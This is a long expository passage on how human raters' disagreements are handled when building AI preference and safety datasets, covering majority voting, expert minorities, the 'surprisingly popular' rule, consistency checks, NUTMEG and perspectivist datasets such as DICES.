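Some raters who disagree with the majority are wrong. In DICES-350, raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's last reply. Oesterling and colleagues found that some raters consistently labeled conversations unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded safely. Keeping these labels as a minority perspective would add errors to the data, though explaining the task again might be better than dismissing the raters.

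Other dissenters had noticed gaps in the instructions. Some considered a reply unsafe if the chatbot changed the subject without correcting a harmful statement, or if it asked a friendly follow-up question about a dangerous topic. The experts labeled such replies safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them.

### Training on what remains

Removing disagreement from the data may also affect the models trained on it. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 answers to gender-related prompts. About three people rated each answer on a five-point scale, and they gave different ratings about 85% of the time. The researchers trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, which they combined in five ways. The table shows the average change in the models'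 toxicity scores compared with the same models without this training. A larger negative number is better.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did. Some of the differences probably come from the amount of data. The unanimous set would contain only about 260 answers, so its poor result is unsurprising. But averaging and using only the first rater both give one label per answer, and averaging worked much better. This suggests the other raters' ratings contain useful information, though part of their value may be that averaging cancels random errors.

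Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting and consensus filtering suppress minority perspectives. In their experiment, these methods produced models that GPT-4o mini judged more toxic, but the experiment did not measure whether those models followed minority raters' preferences less closely. Their demographic results are also mixed. Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, but agreement was equally low within each group, with an alpha of 0.38 for both.

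*RA-DPO* (2026) reports that models trained to detect sexism did worse when their training items were chosen mainly by how much raters agreed on them than when the same number were chosen at random. The models no longer did worse when the chosen items had the same mix of unanimous and divided ratings as the full dataset, which improved one model's test score by 4.0 percentage points. By contrast, NVIDIA's reward models improved slightly when NVIDIA removed high-disagreement pairs. The tasks and tests differ too much to say which result is more typical, but filtering by agreement evidently does not improve every model.

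No published study appears to have removed raters for low agreement, trained a reward model on the remaining labels, and measured how much worse the model predicts a minority's preferences. Fleisig and colleagues removed raters but did not train a model. Ali and colleagues trained models but kept their raters, as did *RA-DPO*, which filtered items instead. There is therefore direct evidence of harm to minority raters' labels, but the harm to people who use the resulting chatbot is still inferred. The size of that second harm would depend on how many raters the project removed, how many labels each pair had, and whether the remaining raters ever chose the minority's answer.

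## When the expert is outvoted

The minority raters in the ten-rater example hold a different view, and no answer key could settle who is right. Other dissenters are right about something most raters cannot check, such as a drug dose or a step in a proof. These questions do have a correct answer, and the consensus may be wrong about it.

### One specialist and four lay raters

Suppose five raters judge preference pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is wrong but persuasive. One rater is a specialist who picks the correct answer 90% of the time. The other four are lay raters who each pick it only 40% of the time, because the wrong answer reads better. All five make their mistakes independently.

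The majority is right if the specialist and at least two lay raters are right (0.9 × 0.525), or if the specialist is wrong and at least three lay raters are right (0.1 × 0.179). These probabilities add up to 49%, which is about the same as chance and far below the specialist's 90%.

The specialist matches each lay rater on 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% of pairs, while two lay raters match each other on 52%. The specialist's average agreement is therefore 42%, and each lay rater's is about 50%. A project that dismisses its lowest scorer would dismiss the specialist first. Average agreement across the group would then rise from 48% to 52%, but the share of correct majority labels would fall from 49% to 35%, counting ties as half correct.

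The gap widens if all four lay raters fall for the same wrong answers. They then always agree with each other and score about 86%, while the specialist stays at 42%.

A latent-truth model can do worse than a majority vote. The labels in the original example would look the same if the specialist were right 10% of the time and the lay raters 60%. A model that assumes most raters beat chance will estimate those accuracies, reverse the specialist's labels, and get only 10% of pairs right.

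Most projects mix such pairs with easier ones. If only a fifth of the pairs are the harder kind and all five raters are right on 90% of the rest, the specialist scores 74% and the lay raters about 75.5%. A fixed cutoff would rarely separate them, but a rule that drops the lowest scorer would still tend to drop the specialist.

### Condorcet's condition

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, a larger group is more likely to reach the correct majority decision if voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time. If each is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

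| Raters voting | Majority correct, each rater right 60% of the time | Majority correct, each rater right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |

When a pair misleads most raters, collecting more labels for it, the usual fix for noisy data, makes the majority label more likely to be wrong. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) adds that when experts are in the minority, no method that uses only the votes can recover the correct answer.

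Professionals can also fail to meet the condition. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked art professionals to place 20th-century artworks in price bands. The average professional had a 30% chance of judging a $100,000 work correctly, but the majority of the panel was right only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once per person.

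### What persuades people who cannot check

The 40% in the example is an assumption. Research on chatbot users gives no general figure, but it identifies features that win an answer votes whether or not it is right.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing answers by models that search the web. Users favored longer answers and answers with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, citations that did not support the claim beside them helped an answer almost as much (coefficient 0.27) as citations that did (0.29). A coefficient of 0.27 means a one-unit advantage on the study's normalized scale raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 57%.

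Researchers voted differently in *SciArena*, where Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected over 20,000 of their votes on answers about scientific literature. Supporting citations helped an answer (0.16), and irrelevant or contradicting ones hurt it (−0.15). Length still helped (0.14), but less than half as much as in Search Arena (0.33). This fits the idea that people who know a subject check what others take on trust. But the comparison is loose because the two platforms had different questions and SciArena stripped formatting from its answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) likewise finds that human judges of research answers penalize citations that don't match the reference list.

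People also respond to tone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants took advice from a person or a language model. The model's messages were about four times as long, and participants rated it more persuasive, likeable and reliable. Arguing for the truth helped human advisers more clearly than it helped the model. In medicine, *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites an MIT study in which patients often trusted AI recommendations more than clinicians', even when the AI was demonstrably wrong. These studies support the example only indirectly, since they measured trust and persuasion, and a rater who compares two answers can at least see that they conflict.

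### Google's rule against skipping

A lay rater who skips a specialist prompt does no harm to its label. Until December 2024, contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini through the outsourcing company GlobalLogic were told to skip tasks if they lacked crucial expertise, such as coding or math. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* recounts TechCrunch's report on the change. The new guidelines read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked the knowledge.

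Google told TechCrunch that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work. Both points have some merit. A lay reader can judge whether a cardiology answer is clear, and a rating that isn't used for training cannot cause a model to learn a false claim. But the ratings can still overstate how well a system works if raters miss errors in its answers.

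The new rule does little harm if Google uses the notes to set aside verdicts on accuracy from raters who admit they lack the knowledge. But if Google counts every verdict equally, raters who would have abstained under the old rule now get a vote. In the example, the old rule would leave only the specialist's label, and the new one would add four votes that are wrong more often than right.

### Experts disagree too

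Professional raters, like lay raters, disagree with one another. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts from each occupation compare unlabeled pieces of work, some by people and some by models. The experts who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average, and grading a comparison took over an hour. Two graders agreed 71% of the time, slightly less often than the contractors who labeled InstructGPT's training data (73%).

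The tasks were far harder than rating chat answers, and the graders also weighed style, structure and appearance. The best model's work matched or beat the human expert's on 47.6% of tasks, so many comparisons must have been close.

Researchers agreed more often in SciArena, where a second researcher with a similar background gave the same verdict on 82% of 400 examples, from 78% in the humanities and social sciences to 87% in healthcare. Researchers who judged the same examples again after at least two weeks repeated their first verdict 94% of the time. If random slips were the only cause of disagreement, two researchers would agree about as often as one researcher judging twice. The drop from 94% to 82% suggests that most of their disagreement came from settled differences in judgment, although some may have remembered their first verdict, which would raise the 94%.

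Agreement also depends on what experts are judging. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 answers that offered emotional support. Their kappa was 0.80 for how much an answer soothed, 0.69 for how much it reframed and 0.40 for how much it endorsed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts rated answers about company reports, and Krippendorff's alpha was close to zero on most qualities. That study calculated alpha separately for each model. If one model's answers were all about equally good, the experts had few real differences to agree on, so alpha may overstate their disagreement.

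### Errors in the reference

Any project that scores raters against an expert's answers inherits the expert's mistakes. SciArena's votes are the answer key for a test of automated judges, and the best judge matched 65.1% of them. A second researcher matched the first only 82% of the time, so a judge that disagrees with a vote is not necessarily wrong. Zhao and colleagues also reviewed 133 votes from the wider research community and considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 defensible but open to dispute, and 12 wrong.

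A faulty reference can come from a model. Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer3-Preference paper points out that GPT-4 determined which response counted as correct for some of RewardBench's hard chat prompts. This favored reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences, although GPT-4 was right on only 86% of the benchmark.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) advises against treating expert labels as ground truth, because three experts who each made 1,050 judgments sometimes reasonably disagreed. A better test of a crowd or a model is whether it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other.

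### Sending prompts to people who know the subject

Routing each pair to specialists in its domain restores Condorcet's condition. If three specialists who are each right 90% of the time judge the pairs in the example, their majority is right 97% of the time. Any two of them agree on 82% of pairs, so a low agreement score is again a sign of a careless rater. HelpSteer3 uses specialist pools in this way, and GDPval's recruiters went further by requiring a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz.

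An annotation project must first recognize which prompts need a specialist. The TAIGHA paper mentions a ChatGPT user who developed bromism, a form of poisoning, after following advice on how to eat less salt. A routing system could easily have classified that question as cooking. Even researchers have narrow expertise. When SciArena's team reviewed a sample of 150 community votes, they could not judge 17 because the subject was unfamiliar.

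Projects also need to test expertise, because people are poor judges of their own. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) asked 309 people to predict races in the 2018 US midterm elections. The majority vote of those who called themselves extremely knowledgeable was right for 77% of the races, compared with 79% for the whole group.

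If a project knows how accurate each rater is, it can keep the lay raters and weight the votes. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove that log-odds weights are the best possible when voters err independently. In the example, the specialist's weight is 2.20 and the four lay raters' weights add up to −1.62, so the specialist always decides. But the project needs gold questions from the same field to learn those accuracies, because all five raters would score about equally on easy prompts.

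### Asking for reasons

Adjudication means that someone reviews a disagreement and settles it, ideally after reading each rater's reasons. A four-to-one vote doesn't show whether the dissenter is a specialist, but if the dissenter writes that the recommended dose is ten times too high, an adjudicator can check the dose. GDPval's graders wrote detailed justifications, and HelpSteer3's raters had to explain each choice in 10 to 50 words.

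Annotators' explanations help only if they can change the outcome. NVIDIA's filter for outlying labels does not use them, so it would discard a specialist's well-argued dissent as readily as a careless mistake.

An adjudicator who does not know the subject may also side with the better-written explanation, much as the lay raters chose the better-written answer. NVIDIA encouraged its raters to search the internet but barred them from using language models, which can write a fluent case for either side. The extra reading also costs money, so adjudication suits projects that can limit it to disputed pairs, although it will then miss pairs on which every rater made the same mistake.

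### The surprisingly popular rule

Prelec and colleagues propose a way to find a knowledgeable minority without knowing who its members are. Each person answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. The method then picks the answer whose share of the votes most exceeds the average share people predicted for it.

The "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer whose actual share of votes most exceeds its predicted share. Rutchick and colleagues illustrate it by asking whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. Suppose 30% of people correctly answer "west" and expect 15% of others to agree. The other 70% answer "east" and expect 90% to agree, which leaves 10% for "west". The average prediction for "west" is 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 10% = 11.5%. Its actual share is 30%, so the rule picks "west".

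The method works because people who know a little-known fact often realize that few others know it, while people who get it wrong expect nearly everyone to agree with them. Confidence is a weaker clue to who is right. When Prelec and colleagues asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said yes, and the two sides were about equally confident.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most people predicted fairly even splits, so their predictions gave the rule little useful information. For art, the rule lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

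In *SP-Rank*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) tested the idea on rankings of countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by auction price, with 1,152 participants. When people ranked four paintings and predicted the usual ranking, the correlation between the combined order and the true one rose from −0.10 to 0.56. Gains were smaller when people gave only their top choice and predicted the most common one, the format closest to a preference pair. Accuracy fell slightly with one of the three voting rules tested.

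The rule helps less when respondents know little. Rutchick and colleagues found that it predicted 51.4% of football games correctly when applied to a whole class of students, compared with 53.9% for majority vote. Among the students who did best on a football quiz, the rule predicted 60.2% correctly, compared with 59.0% for majority vote. The rule also loses its advantage when the majority is usually right. Ai and colleagues show that for a group of language models that each do better than chance, majority vote separates the right answer from the wrong ones at least as well as the rule does, on average.

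Small panels cause a further problem for preference data. Suppose three raters judge an easy pair, each has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong answer by mistake, and all correctly predict that 10% of people will choose it. A single mistake gives that answer 33% of the votes, which makes it surprisingly popular. The rule would then be wrong on 27% of such pairs, compared with 3% for majority vote. A project would need many raters per pair or have to reserve the rule for prompts where its staff suspect that most raters are mistaken.

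The rule also assumes that one answer is correct. When raters split eight to two on a contested item, it picks the minority's answer if raters expected a nine-to-one split and the majority's if they expected seven to three. The result depends on how well raters know each other's tastes, which has no bearing on which answer is better.

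## Telling a dissenting rater from a careless one

Agreement-based filters miss most real spammers and penalize dissenters, so a project needs other evidence that a rater is doing the job, such as the rater's own behavior over time. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) divide labeling error into the difficulty of the item, the rater's stable tendencies, and noise that changes from one occasion to the next. In one of their examples, two people twice judge the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. One says "true" both times and the other says "false" both times, so they differ in what they know or believe. In another, someone makes a slip, saying once that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is and later saying the opposite. A single label from each person would not distinguish the two cases.

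### Asking the same rater twice

The simplest test is to show raters some pairs a second time. In the ten-rater example, both majority and minority raters would repeat 82% of their choices, against 50% for someone flipping a coin. With 20 repeated pairs and a pass mark of 14 matching choices, about 5% of the careful raters would fail and 6% of coin-flippers would pass. The test is much worse at catching mild carelessness. A rater who follows their own view only 80% of the time would repeat 68% of their choices and pass slightly more often than not.

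*How Humans Help LLMs* compares this test with checks by an expert. Its model assumes that a rater judges a share η of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. The chance of making the same choice twice is

$$P(\text{same choice twice}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta\,(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where δ measures how much a careful rater wavers. The chance of matching an expert has the same form, with 1 − δ replaced by a number that measures how strongly rater and expert lean the same way. On close calls that number is near zero, so a match with the expert says little about effort. For three of four preference datasets, the paper estimates that even an ideal expert would need to check between 100 and 500 labels per rater. Repeated pairs need fewer, provided that careful raters waver little.

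That condition may not hold. If the ten people who repeated their comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were careful throughout, their 68% consistency means δ was 0.64, and a typical one of them would fail the 14-out-of-20 test almost half the time. In response, the project kept its raters but tested its models only on pairs for which the rater had called one answer "much better".

Reversing the order of the two answers the second time a pair is shown makes the test stricter, because a spammer who always picks the first answer will then contradict their earlier choice every time. If the order stayed the same, they would appear perfectly consistent. Reversal does not catch a rater who always picks the longer answer.

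Retests can also show that low agreement does not come from carelessness. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters used a five-point scale to score how similar two model responses were. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33 for similarity of meaning. When raters saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, in reverse order, all their new scores were within one point of their original ones. One point is a generous margin on a five-point scale, but the result suggests that the raters had stable but different standards.

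### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many inconsistent answers do not come from bad raters. They classify the responses, rather than the raters, into four types. The examples in the table are scores, on a 100-point scale, that one person gave to the same reply on different occasions.

| Type | Where the answer comes from | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
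| Non-attitude | The rater has no view, but the task demands an answer | A chatbot's reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater builds a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the reply or the task | A reply that only repeats the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
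| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, perhaps not yet settled | A chatbot's agreement with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Train on it and model differences between raters |

The examples come from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone gave two identical replies from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts don't measure how common each type is in PRISM, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent scores. They also classified cases largely by whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the subject, so someone who clicked carelessly on the Kanye West answer would count as having constructed a preference.

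To test the effect of wording, they used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Each of three pairs of prompts made what the researchers considered the same request in different words. A person's two ratings of a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Some of these gaps may reflect a real difference in meaning, since a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the raters as a group scored the first reactor request 15 points higher than the second.

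Four other pairs differed in substance. In one, for example, one prompt asked for a much more graphic description of cruelty to a cat than the other. Raters scored the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points in 7.9% of cases, which is harder to defend as a difference of opinion.

### When removing inconsistent raters changes the verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. This result does not come from a retest. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

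$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{variance expected in random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

They split the raters at the median of this ratio and simulated panels of five, counting scores above 50 as votes for "harmful". Compared with panels from the whole pool, panels from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The total is 28, which would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If the headline figure combines the two counts, removing the less consistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts. The simulation also had no randomly chosen half for comparison, and a random half would change some close verdicts too.

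The ratio has a more serious weakness as a measure of care. A rater who gives 5 to a mild question about privacy and 95 to a request for help with stalking gets a high ratio on that theme, even though both scores are sensible. A rater who gives 60 to everything in the theme gets a ratio of zero.

Raters with higher ratios also tended to give lower average harm scores (correlation −0.65), and the more consistent half scored prompts about 13 points higher than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent ratings are biased towards permissive judgments. Permissive raters may also draw finer distinctions within a theme, in which case this filter would remove their point of view. Retesting raters on identical items avoids that ambiguity.

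Retesting does not catch raters who consistently apply the wrong criterion. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass, as would the DICES raters who judged the user's words instead of the chatbot's reply. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understand the instructions.

They also found that inconsistency varied smoothly across the pool, with no separate cluster of bad raters, so any cutoff is partly arbitrary. Demographic, political and psychological measures predicted almost none of this variation. Whether removing inconsistent raters improves a reward model is still an open question.

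### A separate answer for each group

Ivey and colleagues' model, NUTMEG, is designed to detect both carelessness and dissent from the same set of labels, without repeated items. It extends MACE by giving each item a separate true label for each group of raters, and it starts by treating every option as equally likely. In the model, a rater who answers properly gives their group's label, and one who doesn't follows a personal habit, as in MACE. The software then searches for the group labels, competences and habits that best explain the data. In the ten-rater example, NUTMEG would ideally give all ten raters a competence of 0.80, whereas MACE gives the two minority raters 0.32.

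That result requires enough raters in each group. NUTMEG draws each group's labels independently, so fitting it amounts to running MACE on each group separately, and a minority rater's score depends only on agreement with other minority raters. If the minority group has only two raters and they match on 82% of pairs, they might be equally careful, but it is just as possible that one is perfect and the other guesses on 36% of pairs.

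Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG in simulations where 150 raters, split 80/20 between two groups, labeled 500 items, with five labels per item. Its competence estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. These results are encouraging, but real raters won't behave exactly as the model assumes, as the simulated ones did.

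Recovering a group's true labels takes many more labels per item when the group is small. In simulations with some spam and one item in five contested, five labels per item were enough to recover 92% of the smaller group's true labels when it made up 30% of the pool. When it made up 10%, reaching the same accuracy would have taken more than 15 labels per item.

Results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues grouped raters by gender, age, race or education and trained classifiers on NUTMEG's labels. These classifiers were better at predicting each group's politeness ratings than classifiers trained on majority votes, on MACE's labels or on every individual label. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly, perhaps because raters' disagreements did not align with those groups.

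NUTMEG requires each rater's group as input and assumes that everyone in a group shares one answer, so a rater who dissents from their own group still looks careless. This could happen often, because demographics explain only a small part of most disagreement. Ivey and colleagues suggest forming groups from raters' labeling behavior instead, though they did not test this. Under that approach, spammers who all choose the longer answer could form their own group and appear highly competent.

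### Written reasons and second thoughts

A rater who gave a label by mistake may struggle to defend it a month later. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *VariErr NLI* to separate errors from legitimate differences. Four people, most of them master's students in computational linguistics, labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence makes the other true, false or neither. They could give a pair several labels, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they read everyone's reasons, including their own, without names and marked whether each one made sense. A label counted as an error only if everyone who had given it rejected their own reason.

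In one text, the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". A rater decided that this contradicted the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5. On review, the rater rejected that reasoning, presumably because a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two of the rater's three colleagues accepted the reasoning, so a majority vote among them would have kept the mistake.

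Raters stood by 88.6% of their reasons. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the rejected reasons were removed, but items still averaged 1.5 accepted labels, compared with 1.76 before the review. Errors explained part of the disagreement, and the rest remained after the review. Chew and colleagues later fitted their model to the same data and found evidence of item difficulty, stable differences between raters and momentary noise.

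The dataset can also be used to test whether unpopular labels tend to be errors. A hundred other raters had labeled the same sentences in an earlier project. Of the 100 labels that the fewest of them had chosen, 35 were errors by the self-review standard, well above the 15 expected by chance, but the other 65 were labels that someone still defended a month later. The 100 labels whose reasons were approved by the fewest colleagues included 47 errors, and GPT-4, which also read the reasons, found 46 in its top 100.

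Self-review is slow. Each person spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or about five minutes per item in total. In *EVADE* (2025), language models generate and check the reasons instead. This should take much less human time, but it cannot show whether a particular rater would stand by a label.

The method has two other weaknesses for judging raters. Reading colleagues' reasons might lead a dissenter to give in, although hiding names reduces the social pressure. And a careless rater can approve all of their own reasons without reading them.

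### Predicting a rater from their own labels

If a rater applies a stable standard, their next label should be predictable from their past ones. In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025) showed a language model ten of a rater's labels on possibly offensive comments and had it predict the rest. They then removed raters whose labels it predicted poorly, as measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. A cutoff of 0.45 removed about 30% of raters from one dataset and 45% from another.

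Different language models flagged many of the same raters. Each model flagged the half of the raters whose ratings it predicted worst. Of the raters flagged by either of two models, 60% to 68% were flagged by both. By the same measure, the models' overlap with CrowdTruth, which scores raters by agreement, was 35% to 40% in one dataset and 16% to 20% in the other. Two unrelated methods that each flagged half of the raters would overlap by 33%, so this test measures something other than agreement.

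It is less certain that predictability measures a rater's care. Dutta and colleagues removed the raters whose labels a language model predicted poorly. The model then predicted the combined labels of Democrats, Republicans and Independents better than it did after CrowdTruth filtering, which they treat as evidence of better data. But some improvement was inevitable, because they had kept the raters whom the same model predicted well. The method would also keep a careless rater who called every comment offensive, since those labels would be the easiest to predict.

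One of Dutta and colleagues' examples of inconsistency shows how a dissenter could be judged inconsistent. A rater marked as offensive a comment that opposed government control of abortion but also expressed reservations about abortion and called the protests ridiculous. The same rater accepted a comment that called supporters of a ban "crazies". Dutta and colleagues see a contradiction because both comments oppose government control, but a firm supporter of abortion rights could sincerely give both ratings. The researchers acknowledge that their method lacks a robust way to separate justified disagreement from inconsistency, and that language models may misjudge raters in unfamiliar cultural settings.

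### Predicting other people's answers

Raters can also show that they have read a pair by predicting what others will choose. In the ten-rater example, a minority rater who picks *B* and correctly expects most colleagues to pick *A* has probably understood both answers. Scoring the prediction instead of the choice would give majority and minority raters the same chance of a good score. A spammer could still do well by predicting that most people will prefer the longer answer.

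Careful raters can be poor at predicting how others will label. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) asked raters whether they found comments under US cable news videos offensive, and how people with other political views would label them. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement, Democrats' predictions for Republicans matched Republicans' own labels at 0.127. Republicans' labels agreed slightly more with everyone else's own labels, at 0.154, so asking Democrats to take a Republican's point of view brought no obvious gain. Independents predicted Republicans' labels better, at 0.163.

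Pandita and colleagues measured how well groups understand each other, so their results do not show whether people who predict others' answers well are more careful raters. They also point out that Bayesian truth serum, an established method that pairs a person's answer with their prediction of others' answers, works less well when several answers are valid.

### Reading behavior

Timing and mouse movements can show that a rater never looked at the text. In a study of preference raters, de Langis and colleagues discarded the 1.9% of judgments for which the rater had uncovered less than a tenth of the words. In less extreme cases, the evidence is ambiguous. Raters who agreed with each other had read 58% of the words on average, and those who disagreed had read 57%. Raters often stopped before the end of an answer, especially one they went on to reject, so skipping text can be a sign of either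 carelessness or an easy decision.

Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed, but rewarding it would be a mistake because a project would then select raters who behave like the majority. Recording the time spent takes almost no effort. Tracking which words a rater reads is harder because it requires a special interface, which some participants found slow.

### Comparing the checks

| Check | Extra cost | Careless rater it catches | Dissenter it may lose |
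|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with an obvious winner | A few gold questions | Someone who isn't reading | Very few, if the pairs are truly uncontested |
| Repeated pairs in reverse order | 5–10% | Someone who guesses or follows a position | Someone who wavers on close calls |
| Reworded prompts | 15–25%, including repeats | Someone who reacts to single words | Someone who sees a real difference in meaning |
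| NUTMEG | Group labels and several raters per group | Someone who guesses or follows a habit | Someone who dissents from their own group |
| Reasons and later self-review | About five minutes per item and rater | Someone who misread or answered in haste | Someone whom colleagues' reasons sway |
| Prediction from the rater's own labels | Computing time | Someone erratic | Someone whose views the language model doesn't grasp |
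| Predictions of others' answers | A second question per item | Someone with no idea what the answers say | Someone who misjudges other people |
| Reading time | Almost none | Someone impossibly fast | Someone who decides early |

Ghafouri and colleagues estimated the percentages in the table. None of these checks reliably catches a rater who always prefers the longer answer. Project staff can test for that habit directly by including pairs in which the longer answer is plainly worse.

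### An order of checks for a new pool

The easiest checks to run are also the least likely to penalize an unusual opinion, so a new project can run them on every rater and save the more demanding checks for the cases that remain.

1. **Check that raters are reading.** Include some pairs with an obvious winner, such as a real answer against one that merely repeats the prompt, and look for impossibly short reading times. Dismiss raters only for repeated failures.
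2. **Repeat some pairs with the answers reversed.** Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart and preferably in another session, with 15 to 20 repeats per rater. They suggest basing the pass mark on how much attentive raters vary on clear-cut items. Close calls should count for less, because careful people waver on them. Someone who labels only 50 pairs can't supply enough repeats for a fair score.
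3. **Use low agreement as a reason to ask questions.** Read the written reasons of raters who pass the first two checks but often disagree with others, and ask how they understand the criterion. If one person has misread it, explain it and have them redo the affected pairs. If several people have, rewrite the instructions.
4. **Return a sample of contested pairs to the raters a month later.** Let them withdraw labels that they no longer defend, and have them review their own reasons before they see anyone else's.
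5. **Estimate separate answers where dissenters form a group.** This requires several of them on the same items, which may mean recruiting more people with that background or view. A lone dissenter who has passed the earlier checks should stay in the pool, with their labels stored under their own identifier.

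## Datasets and shared tasks that keep individual labels

When a project stores each rater's labels under an identifier, other researchers can study the disagreement later. Most projects prevent this by merging the labels before they release the data. Perspectivism is the view that projects should keep and model individual labels because differing judgments can each be valid. Its supporters have built datasets on this principle and run contests in which teams try to predict who will disagree.

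### From one truth to many labels

"Truth Is a Lie", a well-known 2015 article by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, argues against assuming a single correct label. It lists seven myths of human annotation, starting with the idea that every example has one true interpretation. Their method, CrowdTruth, treats disagreement as a sign that an item is ambiguous, but it still gives lone dissenters lower worker scores.

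*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) divides perspectivism into two forms. In the weak form, researchers collect many labels per item and combine them into one, usually by some kind of majority vote. In the strong form, they keep all the labels for training and testing. The simplest way to do this is to copy each item into the training set once per label. If eight raters choose *A* and two choose *B*, the pair appears ten times, twice with *B* as the winner.

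Later writers define weak perspectivism differently. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes it as the assumption that a correct answer exists and some raters come closer to it than others, which makes Dawid and Skene's model a perspectivist method. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (Kellert, Kondury and colleagues, 2026) defines weak perspectivism as preserving the individual labels, and strong perspectivism as also using them in training and evaluation. This last definition is the most useful for judging a dataset, because outsiders cannot use disagreement that the dataset's creators have already removed by voting.

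### How the main datasets collect labels

DICES has many raters judge a small number of conversations, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In DICES-350, all 123 raters judged every conversation, and Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters from 12 combinations of age group and race or ethnicity. A second part, DICES-990, has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from 173 raters in the United States and India.

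The researchers flagged careless raters by their behavior rather than by their agreement with others. They measured speed by counting how often each rater spent less than half, a third or a quarter of the median 120 seconds on a conversation. They kept the flagged raters' labels in the release so others could test spam filters on them.

In-house safety experts also labeled the 350 conversations. The crowd's majority disagreed with them on 34% of the conversations. The experts considered 30% unsafe that the majority considered safe, and the reverse happened on 4%. If the project had used the expert labels as gold questions, a rater who always sided with the majority would have scored 66% and failed a 70% cutoff.

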